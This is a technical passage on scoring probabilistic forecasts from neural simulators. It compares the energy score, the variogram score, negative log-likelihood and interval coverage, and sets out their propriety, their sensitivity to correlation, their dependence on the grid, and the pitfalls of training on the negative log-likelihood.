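The energy score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2 if E‖X‖^β is finite. At β = 2, the first term equals the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome plus the forecast's total variance. Subtracting the second term, which equals that variance, leaves only the squared error of the mean, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. Almost everyone uses β = 1. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) cites advice to choose a smaller β for heavy-tailed data, whose higher moments may not exist.

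With β = 1, the score's divergence is half the energy distance D(F, G), so strict propriety means that D is positive unless F = G. For vectors with finitely many entries, this follows from the one-dimensional case. A vector's length is proportional to the average length of its projection onto a line in a random direction, so the energy distance is proportional to the average, over all directions, of the energy distance between the projected distributions. Each of these one-dimensional distances is twice the integral of the squared difference between the projected distributions' cumulative distribution functions. If the average is zero, F and G have the same projection in every direction, so F = G by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

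For a neural operator, which predicts a whole function, the natural setting is a separable Hilbert space, a space with an inner product in which a countable set of basis functions suffices to approximate every element. The square-integrable functions on a region are an example, with ‖u‖² = ∫u². No uniformly random direction exists in infinitely many dimensions, so the projection argument fails. Bülte and colleagues prove strict propriety by another route, for all distributions with a finite E‖X‖:

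1. They start from a theorem of Russell Lyons that separable Hilbert spaces have "strong negative type", which means that D(F, G) is never negative and is zero only if F = G.
2. They fix any point z₀ and define the kernel k(x, x′) = ‖x − z₀‖ + ‖x′ − z₀‖ − ‖x − x′‖. Because of strong negative type, this kernel is characteristic: averaging k(·, X) over a distribution gives a different function for every distribution.
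3. By a theorem of Steinwart and Ziegel, the score ½E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y) + ½k(y, y) is strictly proper whenever k is characteristic.
4. Substituting the kernel makes every term in z₀ cancel, and the energy score remains.

On a grid, the Hilbert-space norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences, each multiplied by the cell area. With this weighting, the score converges as the grid becomes finer, so scores at 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 cells are comparable. Without it, the score for the same forecast of the same function would roughly double from the coarser grid to the finer one.

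### Units and mixed variables

The energy score has the units of the predicted quantity, which is convenient for one variable but awkward for several. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 2 kelvin in temperature and 200 pascals in pressure. The Euclidean distance between forecast and observation is √(2² + 200²) = 200.01, and the temperature error hardly affects it. If pressure is measured in hectopascals, the same errors give √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, and the two variables count equally.

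The usual remedy is to divide each variable by a typical size, such as its standard deviation in the training data. Bülte and colleagues normalise their data before training, and on the sphere they also weight cells by latitude, since cells of a regular latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Pic and colleagues prove that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper when the same one-to-one transformation is first applied to both forecast and outcome, so rescaling by constants fixed in advance keeps the energy score strictly proper. The choice of constants can still change which of two imperfect simulators scores better, so a published energy score is hard to interpret unless the constants are also reported.

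Another option is to compute a separate energy score for each variable and add the results. The sum is proper, but it ignores dependence between variables such as wind and pressure.

Scale also affects averages over test cases. The energy score is proportional to the size of the field's deviations, so a violent flow with errors ten times as large as a calm one's counts ten times as much. Pic and colleagues cite Bolin and Wallin, who showed that sums of scores can give more weight to cases with larger deviations in this way and proposed scores that do not depend on local scale.

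### What remains when there are many cells

Strict propriety does not determine how much an error in the distribution raises the expected score, and for large fields the increase can be tiny. Write B² for the squared bias summed over cells, V_F for the forecast variance summed over cells, and V_G for the same sum for the truth. For independent draws X from the forecast and Y from the truth,

E‖X − Y‖² = B² + V_F + V_G and E‖X − X′‖² = 2V_F.

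These identities are exact, whatever the correlations between cells. The score needs the mean of the distance, not of its square, but for many weakly dependent cells the distance is almost constant. Take 4,096 independent cells with variance 1. The squared distance between two draws is a sum of 4,096 terms, with mean 8,192 and standard deviation 181, so the distance itself is 90.5 give or take 1. We can then replace the mean distance by the root of the mean squared distance:

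expected ES ≈ √(B² + V_F + V_G) − ½√(2V_F).

To leading order, the expected score depends on the forecast only through its bias and its total variance. For a given bias, the best total variance is V_F = V_G + B², so a biased simulator does best by widening its spread to cover the bias. How the forecast divides the variance among cells, and how the cells vary together, appear only in smaller corrections. For Gaussian distributions with the correct mean and total variance V, expanding one step further gives a relative increase in the score of about

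(sum of squared errors in the entries of the covariance matrix) / 8V².

The table applies these formulas to Gaussian fields on a 64 by 64 grid, where the true variance is 1 in every cell. The cells are independent except in the last row of the table, where the true correlation at a distance of r cells is e^(−r/4). Each entry is the increase over the score of the true distribution.

| Error in the forecast | Energy score | CRPS averaged over cells |
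|---|---|---|
| Mean off by half a standard deviation in every cell | 12% | 12% |
| Standard deviation half the true value | 8% | 8% |
| Standard deviation twice the true value | 16% | 16% |
| Variance 0.1 in half the cells and 1.9 in the rest | 0.0025% | 10% |
| No correlation between cells | 0.07% | 0 |

The fourth forecast is badly wrong in every cell. In the cells with variance 0.1, its 95% intervals contain only 46% of outcomes. Yet its energy score is nearly perfect because the total variance is correct.

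The results of Bülte and colleagues on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation show a similar pattern. They trained two networks on the energy score, one that draws Gaussian noise separately for each cell and one that uses dropout. The networks' energy scores (0.608 and 0.620) and the errors of their mean predictions each differed by 2%, but their average CRPS differed by 16% (0.474 and 0.550). The most likely explanation is that the dropout network's total spread was about right but was in the wrong cells or had the wrong shape. The Gaussian network had the best energy score of all the methods compared, although noise drawn separately for each cell is a poor model of a smooth flame front.

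Statisticians found the same weakness in two-sample tests that use the energy distance to decide whether two data sets come from one distribution. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that in high dimension the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance (the trace of the covariance matrix). *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) attributes this limitation to the Euclidean distance. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) adds that the energy test is more powerful for differences in location than in scale.

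Changing the distance helps in part. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, find that the sum of absolute differences over the entries can detect any difference between the distributions of individual entries. With that distance, the energy score becomes the sum of the cells' CRPS values, which explains the 10% in the table. But this sum does not depend on the correlation between cells. Zhu and Shao also show that, in high dimension with small or moderate samples, tests based on any of these distances fail to distinguish two distributions whose individual entries have the same distributions and which differ only in other respects.

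The approximation is inaccurate when large-scale correlation is strong. It requires a large effective number of independent cells, defined as V² divided by the sum of squared entries of the covariance matrix. This number is 4,096 for the independent cells above and roughly 170 for those with correlation e^(−r/4). If the whole field rises and falls together, it is 1, and the distance between two draws varies as much as it would for a single number. For a perfect forecast of such a field, the approximation gives an energy score 25% too high. Pressure and temperature fields often have a few dominant large-scale patterns, so their effective number of cells lies between these extremes. The approximation also fails when the forecast leaves the amplitude of the whole field uncertain, for instance because a storm may or may not form, since all cells then share one source of uncertainty.

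### How much a wrong correlation costs

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, warned forecasters that the energy score responds weakly to errors in correlation. They studied forecasts of two Gaussian variables, introducing one error at a time in the mean, variance or correlation. For each error they computed the relative change, which is the increase in expected score divided by the score of the true distribution. The largest possible error in correlation, treating two identical variables as independent, raised the score by only 7.4%. When the true correlation was 0.8, forecasting zero correlation raised the score by less than 4%, and forecasting 0.4 raised it by less than 2%.

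They also derived how much the energy score rises when a forecast ignores perfect correlation among n variables. The true distribution scores σ√(n/π), and the relative increase grows with n but levels off below 15%. The increase is this large only because the correlation extends over the whole field, which is the case where the approximation above fails. With short-range correlation, the relative increase falls towards zero as cells are added.

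Pinson and Tastu describe the score as far more sensitive to the mean than to the variance, with errors in the mean changing it 50 times as much. Much of that gap comes from the errors they chose, since some of their means were off by more than ten standard deviations. For errors of comparable size, like those in the table above, the score changes by similar amounts.

Ziel and Berk repeated the study and found the same small percentage changes in the energy score, but drew a different conclusion. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast correlation of 0.3, the energy score changed by about 5%. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends only on the forecast's mean and covariance and is equivalent to a Gaussian log-likelihood, changed by about 175%. Ziel and Berk argue that such percentages do not show how well a score separates good forecasts from bad ones.

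Adding a constant to a score changes every percentage difference without changing the rankings. For example, for two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the true distribution's expected Dawid–Sebastiani score is log(1 − ρ²) + 2. This is 0.98 at ρ = −0.8, but it is zero when ρ is close to −0.93, where any error would be an infinite relative change.

Ziel and Berk prefer the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error, so a small difference can be strong evidence if it is consistent across cases. They used 512 test cases and 16,384 draws per forecast. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more for forecast correlations of at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for Gaussian data, did only slightly better, reaching that level at 0.4 and −0.4.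 They also designed a score that multiplies the CRPS by an energy score computed on ranks. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this score more than doubled the relative change, to about 12%, but it generally gave weaker test statistics than the plain energy score.

In a further experiment, they made the errors comparable by choosing each one to lower the likelihood by the same amount. The energy score's relative change was still largest for errors in the mean, followed by the variance and then the correlation. But the average test statistic was between about 3 and 8 for every kind of error, so the energy score detected them all.

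Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, tested more realistic forecasts. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. Each model in turn served as the true model and supplied 5,000 simulated outcomes per date, which they used to score all eight. They compared the energy score with three versions of the variogram score (defined below), which differ in an exponent p. They measured separation mainly by the average ratio of a model's score to the true model's. They also counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. The table gives these error rates for one choice of true model, across the three data sets.

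| Score | Average ratio to the true model's score | Error rate on single outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 1.23 | about 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 5.30 | about 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The variogram score with p = 2 had by far the largest ratio but was also the least reliable. This is partly because it grows with the fourth power of the data's scale, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate its average. Alexander and colleagues conclude that a large ratio is useful only together with a low error rate, and recommend p = 0.5.

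The objection to relative change is therefore sound, but the energy score is still a weak test of correlation in large fields. Ziel and Berk varied one feature at a time in two dimensions, with thousands of draws. Real simulators differ in bias, spread and correlation at once, and usually supply far fewer members. It is more useful to compare the sizes of different errors that raise the score equally, because adding a constant to the score does not change that comparison. In the 64 by 64 example, ignoring all correlation raises the score about as much as shifting the mean by 4% of a standard deviation in every cell. A simulator with realistic spatial patterns could therefore score worse than one with no spatial correlation because of a bias too small for most users to notice.

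### The variogram score

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed a score aimed at dependence in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It compares differences between pairs of cells:

VS_p(F, y) = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j, the weights w_ij are not negative, and p is positive. If neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, the differences between them are small. A forecast that treats the cells as independent predicts differences that are too large, and its score rises. Like the energy score, the variogram score needs only members and no density. In the example of Ziel and Berk with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, its relative change was about 25%.

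The exponent p in the variogram score is usually 0.5 or 1. The default in *variogram_score_multivariate* is 0.5, and according to its documentation, lower values make the score more robust to outliers. With p = 0.5, the variogram score also has the same units as the energy score.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on the forecast only through the average of |X_i − X_j|^p for each pair. In the example at the start of this section, the members' pressures differ between the two cells by 7, 14 and 11, and the observed difference is 10. With p = 0.5 and weights of 1, the average of √7, √14 and √11 is 3.235, √10 is 3.162, and the score is 2 × 0.072², or about 0.01. If we add 100 to every predicted pressure, the energy score rises from 2 to 143, while the variogram score stays at 0.01. The variogram score also stays the same if we shift all cells of each member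 by that member's own random offset, which changes the forecast's uncertainty about the overall pressure level but not the differences between cells. The variogram score therefore cannot replace the energy score, but together they detect more kinds of forecast error.

A grid of 4,096 cells has 8.4 million pairs, and most are too far apart to be informative about local structure. Pic and colleagues relay advice from Scheuerer and Hamill to make the weights proportional to the inverse of the distance between locations, which reduces the noise from distant pairs. Setting the weights of distant pairs to zero also reduces computation, but it ignores errors in large-scale patterns.

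## Negative log-likelihood

For a forecast with density f and an outcome y, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL(f, y) = −log f(y),

with the natural logarithm. A density is a probability per unit of the predicted quantity, so it can exceed 1, and negative values of the NLL are common. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

NLL = ½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term is a constant, about 0.92. The second favors narrow forecasts, since halving σ lowers it by 0.69 whatever the outcome. The third is the squared error divided by twice the stated variance, so halving σ quadruples it. The table shows how the terms balance when the outcome is 1 unit from the forecast's mean.

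| Stated σ | log σ | Squared-error term | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.005 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 50 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 5,000 | 4,996 |

Compared with σ = 1, a standard deviation ten times too large raises the NLL by 1.8, and one ten times too small raises it by 47. The NLL grows without limit as σ shrinks further. The CRPS of the forecast in the last row is only 0.99, because the CRPS cannot exceed the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome.

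The NLL depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome, a property called locality. Suppose the observed pressure is 10. One forecast spreads its probability evenly between 10.1 and 10.2, and another between 50 and 60. Both have zero density at 10, so both have an infinite NLL, although the first has a CRPS of 0.13 and the second has a CRPS of 43.

Waghmare and Ziegel report a 1979 result by Bernardo that the NLL is essentially the only differentiable proper score of this kind. Such a score has the form s(f(y)). If g is the true density, minimising the average ∫ g(y) s(f(y)) dy over all densities f requires g(y) s′(f(y)) to have the same value at every y. A proper score must reach its minimum at f = g, so z s′(z) must be constant and s must be a multiple of the logarithm.

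### The case for the NLL and the case against it

The expected NLL of a forecast exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The difference between two distributions' total NLLs on the same outcomes is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If both distributions are fully known and the outcomes came from one of them, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false alarms is more likely to detect the alternative than one that compares this ratio with a threshold. Studies of how well other scores distinguish between forecasts therefore use the NLL as a benchmark. The lemma assumes that one of the two distributions is exactly right, so it does not determine which of two imperfect simulators is better.

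The main objection to NLL is that a few values can dominate the average. If the forecast for a field of 4,096 cells is a correct Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average NLL is about 1.42. Changing the forecast standard deviation to 0.001 in a single cell where the error is 1 raises that cell's NLL to almost 500,000 and the average to about 123. The average CRPS changes by about 0.0001.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, show the same effect with trained networks. They fitted models to a noisy cosine curve on inputs between 0 and 1, leaving out training data between 0.35 and 0.65. On test inputs from the whole range, the true distribution had an NLL of −1.6, a deep ensemble 36.4 and an energy-based model (a network that learns a density up to a constant) 31.2. If the test inputs were evenly spread and the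 ensemble matched the true distribution outside the gap, its average NLL inside the gap would have been about 125. A calibration error based on observed frequencies also showed both models failing, but it ranked the ensemble ahead of the energy-based model.

Predicting a distribution with the wrong tails has a similar effect. An outcome ten standard deviations from the mean has an NLL of 50.9 under a Gaussian, but 11.3 under a Student's t distribution with the same variance and five degrees of freedom.

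Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on how people use the forecast. An engineer who designs for events with a stated probability of one in a million needs to know if they actually happen every week. But someone who wants a summary of typical performance over thousands of cells learns little from an average determined mostly by one cell.

Like other proper scores, the NLL can show which of two models is better but not how good either is. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (Ethier, 2025) points out that a poor NLL may come from inaccurate predictions, miscalibrated uncertainty or both, so it reports error, coverage and interval width separately.

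### Three quantities under one name

Papers on learned simulators use "NLL" for at least three different calculations.

| Quantity | What it requires | Does it detect wrong correlations between cells? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint NLL | The forecast's own density for the whole field | Yes |
| Pointwise Gaussian NLL | A mean and variance for each cell | No |
| NLL of a density fitted to samples | Ensemble members and a choice of density | Only if the fitted density includes them |

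For a Gaussian forecast of d cells with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the joint NLL is

½[d log(2π) + log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)].

The determinant measures the volume over which the forecast is spread. The last term measures the error relative to the forecast covariance of the cells, so a smooth error adds little to the negative log-likelihood if smooth errors are likely under the forecast.

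Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026) describe a simulator with such a density in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*. They freeze a trained neural operator and model its error as a Gaussian process, so the errors at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The errors at two points are strongly correlated if the points are close in space, belong to similar inputs and produce similar features inside the network. Exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so they train on random subsets.

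Other models define a joint density over only part of their output. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the force on each atom and a full 3 × 3 matrix describing that force's uncertainty. The likelihood includes correlations between the three components of a force but not between forces on different atoms.

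A joint NLL can be very sensitive to correlation. For example, suppose each cell in a line of 64 has variance 1, and cells r apart have correlation e^(−r/4). A forecast that gives each cell the correct distribution but treats the cells as independent has an expected joint NLL of 90.8, against 61.4 for the true distribution. The same mistake raises the energy score by about 0.6% and leaves the pointwise Gaussian NLL unchanged.

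### The pointwise form and the Dawid–Sebastiani score

Bülte and colleagues compute the pointwise Gaussian NLL from 100 samples per forecast and average it over the cells. Up to constants, this is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Philip Dawid and Paola Sebastiani introduced in 1999. For one cell, that score is

DSS = log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

so the Gaussian NLL is half of it plus 0.92. If the outcome has mean m and variance s², the expected score, which Pic and colleagues derive, is

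log σ² + [(μ − m)² + s²]/σ².

The expected score is lowest when the forecast mean μ and variance σ² equal the true mean m and variance s², so the score is proper. It depends on no other feature of either distribution, so it is not strictly proper. For example, suppose a front has either passed a cell or not, and the value there is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A forecast of exactly this distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and the Gaussian formula gives it an expected score of 1.42. A standard Gaussian forecast gets the same score, although it puts 68% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the outcome never falls.

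Bülte and colleagues describe the NLL as strictly proper, which is true when it is computed from the forecast's own density. The Gaussian formula applied to samples from a dropout network is not strictly proper, because the network's output need not be Gaussian. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) likewise classifies the Dawid–Sebastiani score as proper but not strictly proper.

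The version for several variables, which Ziel and Berk tested, does respond to correlation but is hard to compute from an ensemble. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes that the sample covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more members than variables. AIFS ENS, with 51 members, could therefore be scored on at most 50 grid values at a time. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each member, avoids the Gaussian assumption, but its NLL depends on how wide the analyst makes the bumps.

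*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) shows that the NLL of a Gaussian fitted to an ensemble is biased even when the covariance matrix has an inverse, and that the bias depends on the number of members. For a single Gaussian variable, the true distribution has an expected NLL of 1.42. A Gaussian fitted to an ensemble drawn from that distribution has an average NLL of 1.98 with 5 members and 1.43 with 100. The smaller ensemble scores worse because its spread is sometimes far too small.

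### Units and grid resolution

A density changes with the unit of measurement. If a researcher converts pressures from hectopascals to pascals, each cell's density falls by a factor of 100 and the NLL rises by 4.6 per cell, or by about 18,900 for a joint NLL over 4,096 cells. The differences between forecasts stay the same because the conversion adds the same amount to each NLL. But NLLs from different papers are not comparable if the same data were normalised differently. Some formulas also omit the constant ½ log(2π), which lowers the NLL by 0.92 per cell.

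Changing the grid is a more serious problem because it changes the number of variables. If we return to the correlated line of 64 cells and sample the same random function at more and more points, the perfect forecast has the following expected joint NLL.

| Points on the same line | Expected joint NLL of the true distribution |
|---|---|
| 64 | 61 |
| 128 | 86 |
| 256 | 90 |
| 512 | 10 |
| 1,024 | −328 |

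Each extra point adds a term to the sum, which at first raises the total. As the points move closer together, each value becomes almost predictable from its neighbours, so its conditional density grows and the total falls towards minus infinity. Dividing by the number of points does not prevent this, since the average also falls without limit.

Differences in joint NLL between forecasts can also depend on the grid. If a forecast has the correct mean and correlations but its standard deviation is 1% too large everywhere, its expected joint NLL is 0.4 too high on a 64 by 64 grid and 1.6 too high on a 128 by 128 grid. The excess grows in proportion to the number of cells, although the relative error in the standard deviation stays the same.

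A distribution over whole functions has no natural density. A density needs a reference measure, which for a finite vector is ordinary volume. Ordinary volume has no useful equivalent in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, one along each coordinate direction. If volume did not depend on position, these small balls would all have the same volume, and that volume would have to be zero or the large ball's would be infinite. A chosen Gaussian process can be the reference instead, but an otherwise identical process with a standard deviation 1% larger has no density with respect to it.

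A joint NLL is therefore a poor way to compare a neural operator's forecasts across grids. The pointwise Gaussian NLL averages over cells and ignores their dependence, so it is stable across grids, as is the area-weighted energy score.

### Forecasts without spread and forecasts from different families

A deterministic forecast has no density, so Bülte and colleagues leave the NLL blank for their deterministic network. The usual fix is to add a little Gaussian noise, but the NLL then depends heavily on the noise's standard deviation. For an error of 0.1, the NLL is 46 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 4,994 with one of 0.001.

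An ensemble with very little spread has almost the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested five separately trained networks on simulated liquid water. The ensemble had the best energy score of all the methods, 0.64, but its Gaussian NLL was 238 and its 95% intervals contained only 25.5% of outcomes. They then fitted a single variance correction on validation data. This lowered the NLL to 2.74 and raised coverage to 93.1%, while the energy score became slightly worse, at 0.67. (The very large NLL values reported for some neural operators also come from forecasts with too little spread.)

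Wang and colleagues' own model had an NLL of 1.31, but they caution that the likelihoods have different forms, Gaussian for the ensembles and Student's t for their model. The comparison is legitimate in principle, since the NLL is proper across all families of densities for the same outcome in the same units. Its meaning is less clear because their model both predicts a shape for the uncertainty of each force and has heavier tails, and these two effects cannot be separated using the NLL alone. The evaluators also chose the Gaussian for the ensemble, and a heavy-tailed density around the same five predictions would have given a different NLL. Wang and colleagues describe the energy score as directly comparable across families because it needs only samples. On that score, the corrected ensemble and their model were practically equal, at 0.67 and 0.68.

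### Training on the NLL

Many networks that output a mean and a variance learn both by minimising the Gaussian NLL, and this often works. Ethier trained a small network to predict how much a radio signal weakens between transmitter and receiver, and tested it on cities left out of training. Its 95% intervals contained 95.1% of outcomes, compared with 93.2% for a similar network with one constant variance. The two networks had the same typical error. The predicted variance was highest for some physically simple cases, such as an unobstructed path, because the training set contained few of them.

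The known failure occurs because the predicted variance scales the updates to the mean. Each training step moves the predicted mean by an amount proportional to (y − μ)/σ². If the predicted variance matches the squared error, this becomes 1/(y − μ), so a point with an error of 0.01 produces an update 100 times as large as one with an error of 1. With squared-error training, larger errors produce larger updates.

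*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrates the result on a sine wave with very little noise. The network first finds roughly the best straight line and widens its variance to match the errors. Where it then begins to follow the curve, the variance shrinks and those points gain weight relative to the others, which the network then stops improving on. After 10 million updates with NLL, the fit was still poor, whereas training with squared error had reached the best fit within 100,000. The true mean minimises the expected NLL, so the poor fit comes from how training proceeds.

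Ignoring points with high variance is useful if they are truly noisy, but in a simulator they may just be hard to predict. When Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict how a pushed object slides, the NLL-trained network ignored the points that captured the physical interactions.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a modified loss, β-NLL, which multiplies each point's NLL by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1 the predicted mean is trained exactly as it would be under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. On a simulated robot arm that moves objects, this setting reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and also improved the likelihood. Training with a Student's t likelihood improved the likelihood further but gave a higher error of 0.00117. The weighted loss is for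 training only, and its value does not measure forecast quality.

Two other repairs are common. In the natural parameterisation, the network outputs μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that this needed more training steps but was much more stable. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that it can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise, as is usually the case with a solver. The "Faithful" method trains the mean with squared error and stops the variance loss from changing the layers the two outputs share. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric regression, uses all three repairs as baselines.

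The original problem may be less common than these repairs imply. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, compared the methods on molecules, images and tabular data. They continued training until the mean stopped improving and then multiplied each method's variances by a constant fitted on held-out data. Under these conditions they generally did not see the failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the mean had converged.

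They did find the opposite failure, in which the predicted variance collapses because the network is large enough to fit its training data almost exactly. Without the correction on held-out data, the test NLL of every jointly trained method was extremely poor. Their alternative is to train a network only to predict the mean, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit linear variance predictors to its intermediate layers. The table gives their results for one molecular energy.

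| Training method | Mean absolute error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one constant variance | 5.64 | −2.85 |
| Ordinary NLL | 5.89 | −2.93 |
| Natural parameterisation | 5.96 | −2.98 |
| β-NLL | 5.48 | −2.86 |
| Faithful | 5.62 | −2.32 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | 5.64 | −3.46 |

For this energy, learning the variance jointly was barely better than using one constant variance, and Faithful was worse. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that a network trained only for the mean may discard information that the variance needs, so they use intermediate layers. On California house prices, however, β-NLL had a better NLL than fitting the variance afterwards, at 0.43 against 0.52.

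Training with the NLL can still be unstable. Wang and colleagues trained networks with the Gaussian NLL on forces, which the networks compute as derivatives of a predicted energy. Some training runs failed to converge, and for azobenzene the mean absolute error was 0.64, compared with 0.14 for an ensemble trained without a variance output. Jordahn and colleagues did not test networks that predict whole fields from a solver, so it is unknown whether longer training and a held-out correction are enough for those networks. A practical safeguard is to train a second network with squared error alone. If the NLL-trained network has a much larger error, this suggests that it has widened its variance instead of learning the mean.

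## Coverage at a nominal level

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals, so computing it requires only a count, not a distance or a density. At a nominal level of 1 − α, the interval runs from the α/2 quantile of the predictive distribution to the 1 − α/2 quantile. For example, a 95% interval (α = 0.05) runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. The table shows five forecasts of the pressure in one cell with 80% intervals, which run from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.

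| Case | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | Width | Outcome | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13.5 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

Four of the five outcomes are inside, so the coverage is 80%. This matches the nominal level, but five cases are far too few to test calibration. A forecast is overconfident if its coverage is below the nominal level and underconfident if its coverage is above it.

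Some researchers instead use the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, which contains 68% of outcomes if the forecast is Gaussian and correct. The coverage of such an interval depends on whether the quantity is expressed as a logarithm. Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, trained a network to estimate cloud properties from the sunlight that clouds reflect. For thin, partial cover by liquid-water clouds, the intervals contained 71.5% of outcomes for the logarithm of optical thickness but 85.0% for optical thickness itself, although both came from the same forecasts. Taking a logarithm preserves order, so it doesn't change the coverage of an interval between quantiles.

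### Calibration curves and the probability integral transform

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots coverage against the nominal level. If a Gaussian forecast has the right mean but half the right standard deviation, its 50% intervals contain 26% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contain 67%, so the curve lies below the diagonal. With twice the right standard deviation, the intervals contain 82% and 99.99% of outcomes, and the curve lies above the diagonal.

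The probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome y. It contains the same information as coverage and more, since the outcome lies inside the 95% interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.025 and 0.975. Gneiting (2004), in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*, notes that a flat histogram of PIT values is equivalent to correct coverage at all levels. A U-shaped histogram indicates too little spread, because too many outcomes fall in the tails of their forecasts. A hump in the middle indicates too much spread.

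The equivalence holds only if "all levels" includes one-sided intervals. Suppose that each outcome behaves like the larger of two independent draws from its forecast. The outcome then falls below the forecast's τ-quantile with probability τ², and the central interval contains it with probability

(1 − α/2)² − (α/2)² = 1 − α.

As Haußmann and colleagues point out, a method can have correct coverage and still be biased. For example, every central interval can have exactly the right coverage even though 75% of outcomes lie above the forecast median. In this example, the calibration curve for central intervals lies on the diagonal, but the PIT histogram slopes steeply upwards.

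Correct coverage at one level is also weak evidence of correct coverage at other levels. Suppose that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that a Gaussian forecast has a standard deviation chosen so that its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes. Its 50% intervals then contain 64% of outcomes and its 99% intervals contain 98%, so outcomes fall outside the 99% intervals twice as often as they should.

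Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, describe several ways to reduce the curve to one number, such as the average absolute gap between coverage and nominal level. The doubled misses in the Laplace example barely affect this average, because they amount to a gap of only one percentage point. Wibbeke and colleagues compared such calibration measures across 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results for the same forecasts.

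### Why width matters

Coverage is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who randomly issues an unlimited interval 95% of the time and an empty one 5% of the time has 95% coverage but gives no information about any outcome. If higher coverage counted as better, the same forecaster could reach 100% by always issuing the unlimited interval.

Researchers therefore also report the average width, but the two figures together can still be manipulated. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another tells a random three quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0". Both doctors' intervals have 60% coverage, but the second doctor's are narrower on average, at 3.75 years against 4.

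Min and colleagues applied this trick to conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out cases to adjust intervals until they reach the nominal level on average. In one test, the errors formed two clusters, one on either side of the prediction. They replaced a random 4% of the intervals with single points and raised the nominal level of the others from 80% to 83.3%. The higher level hardly widened those intervals, because their ends already lay within the clusters. The average width fell from 21.9 to 21.3, and the coverage stayed close to 80%.

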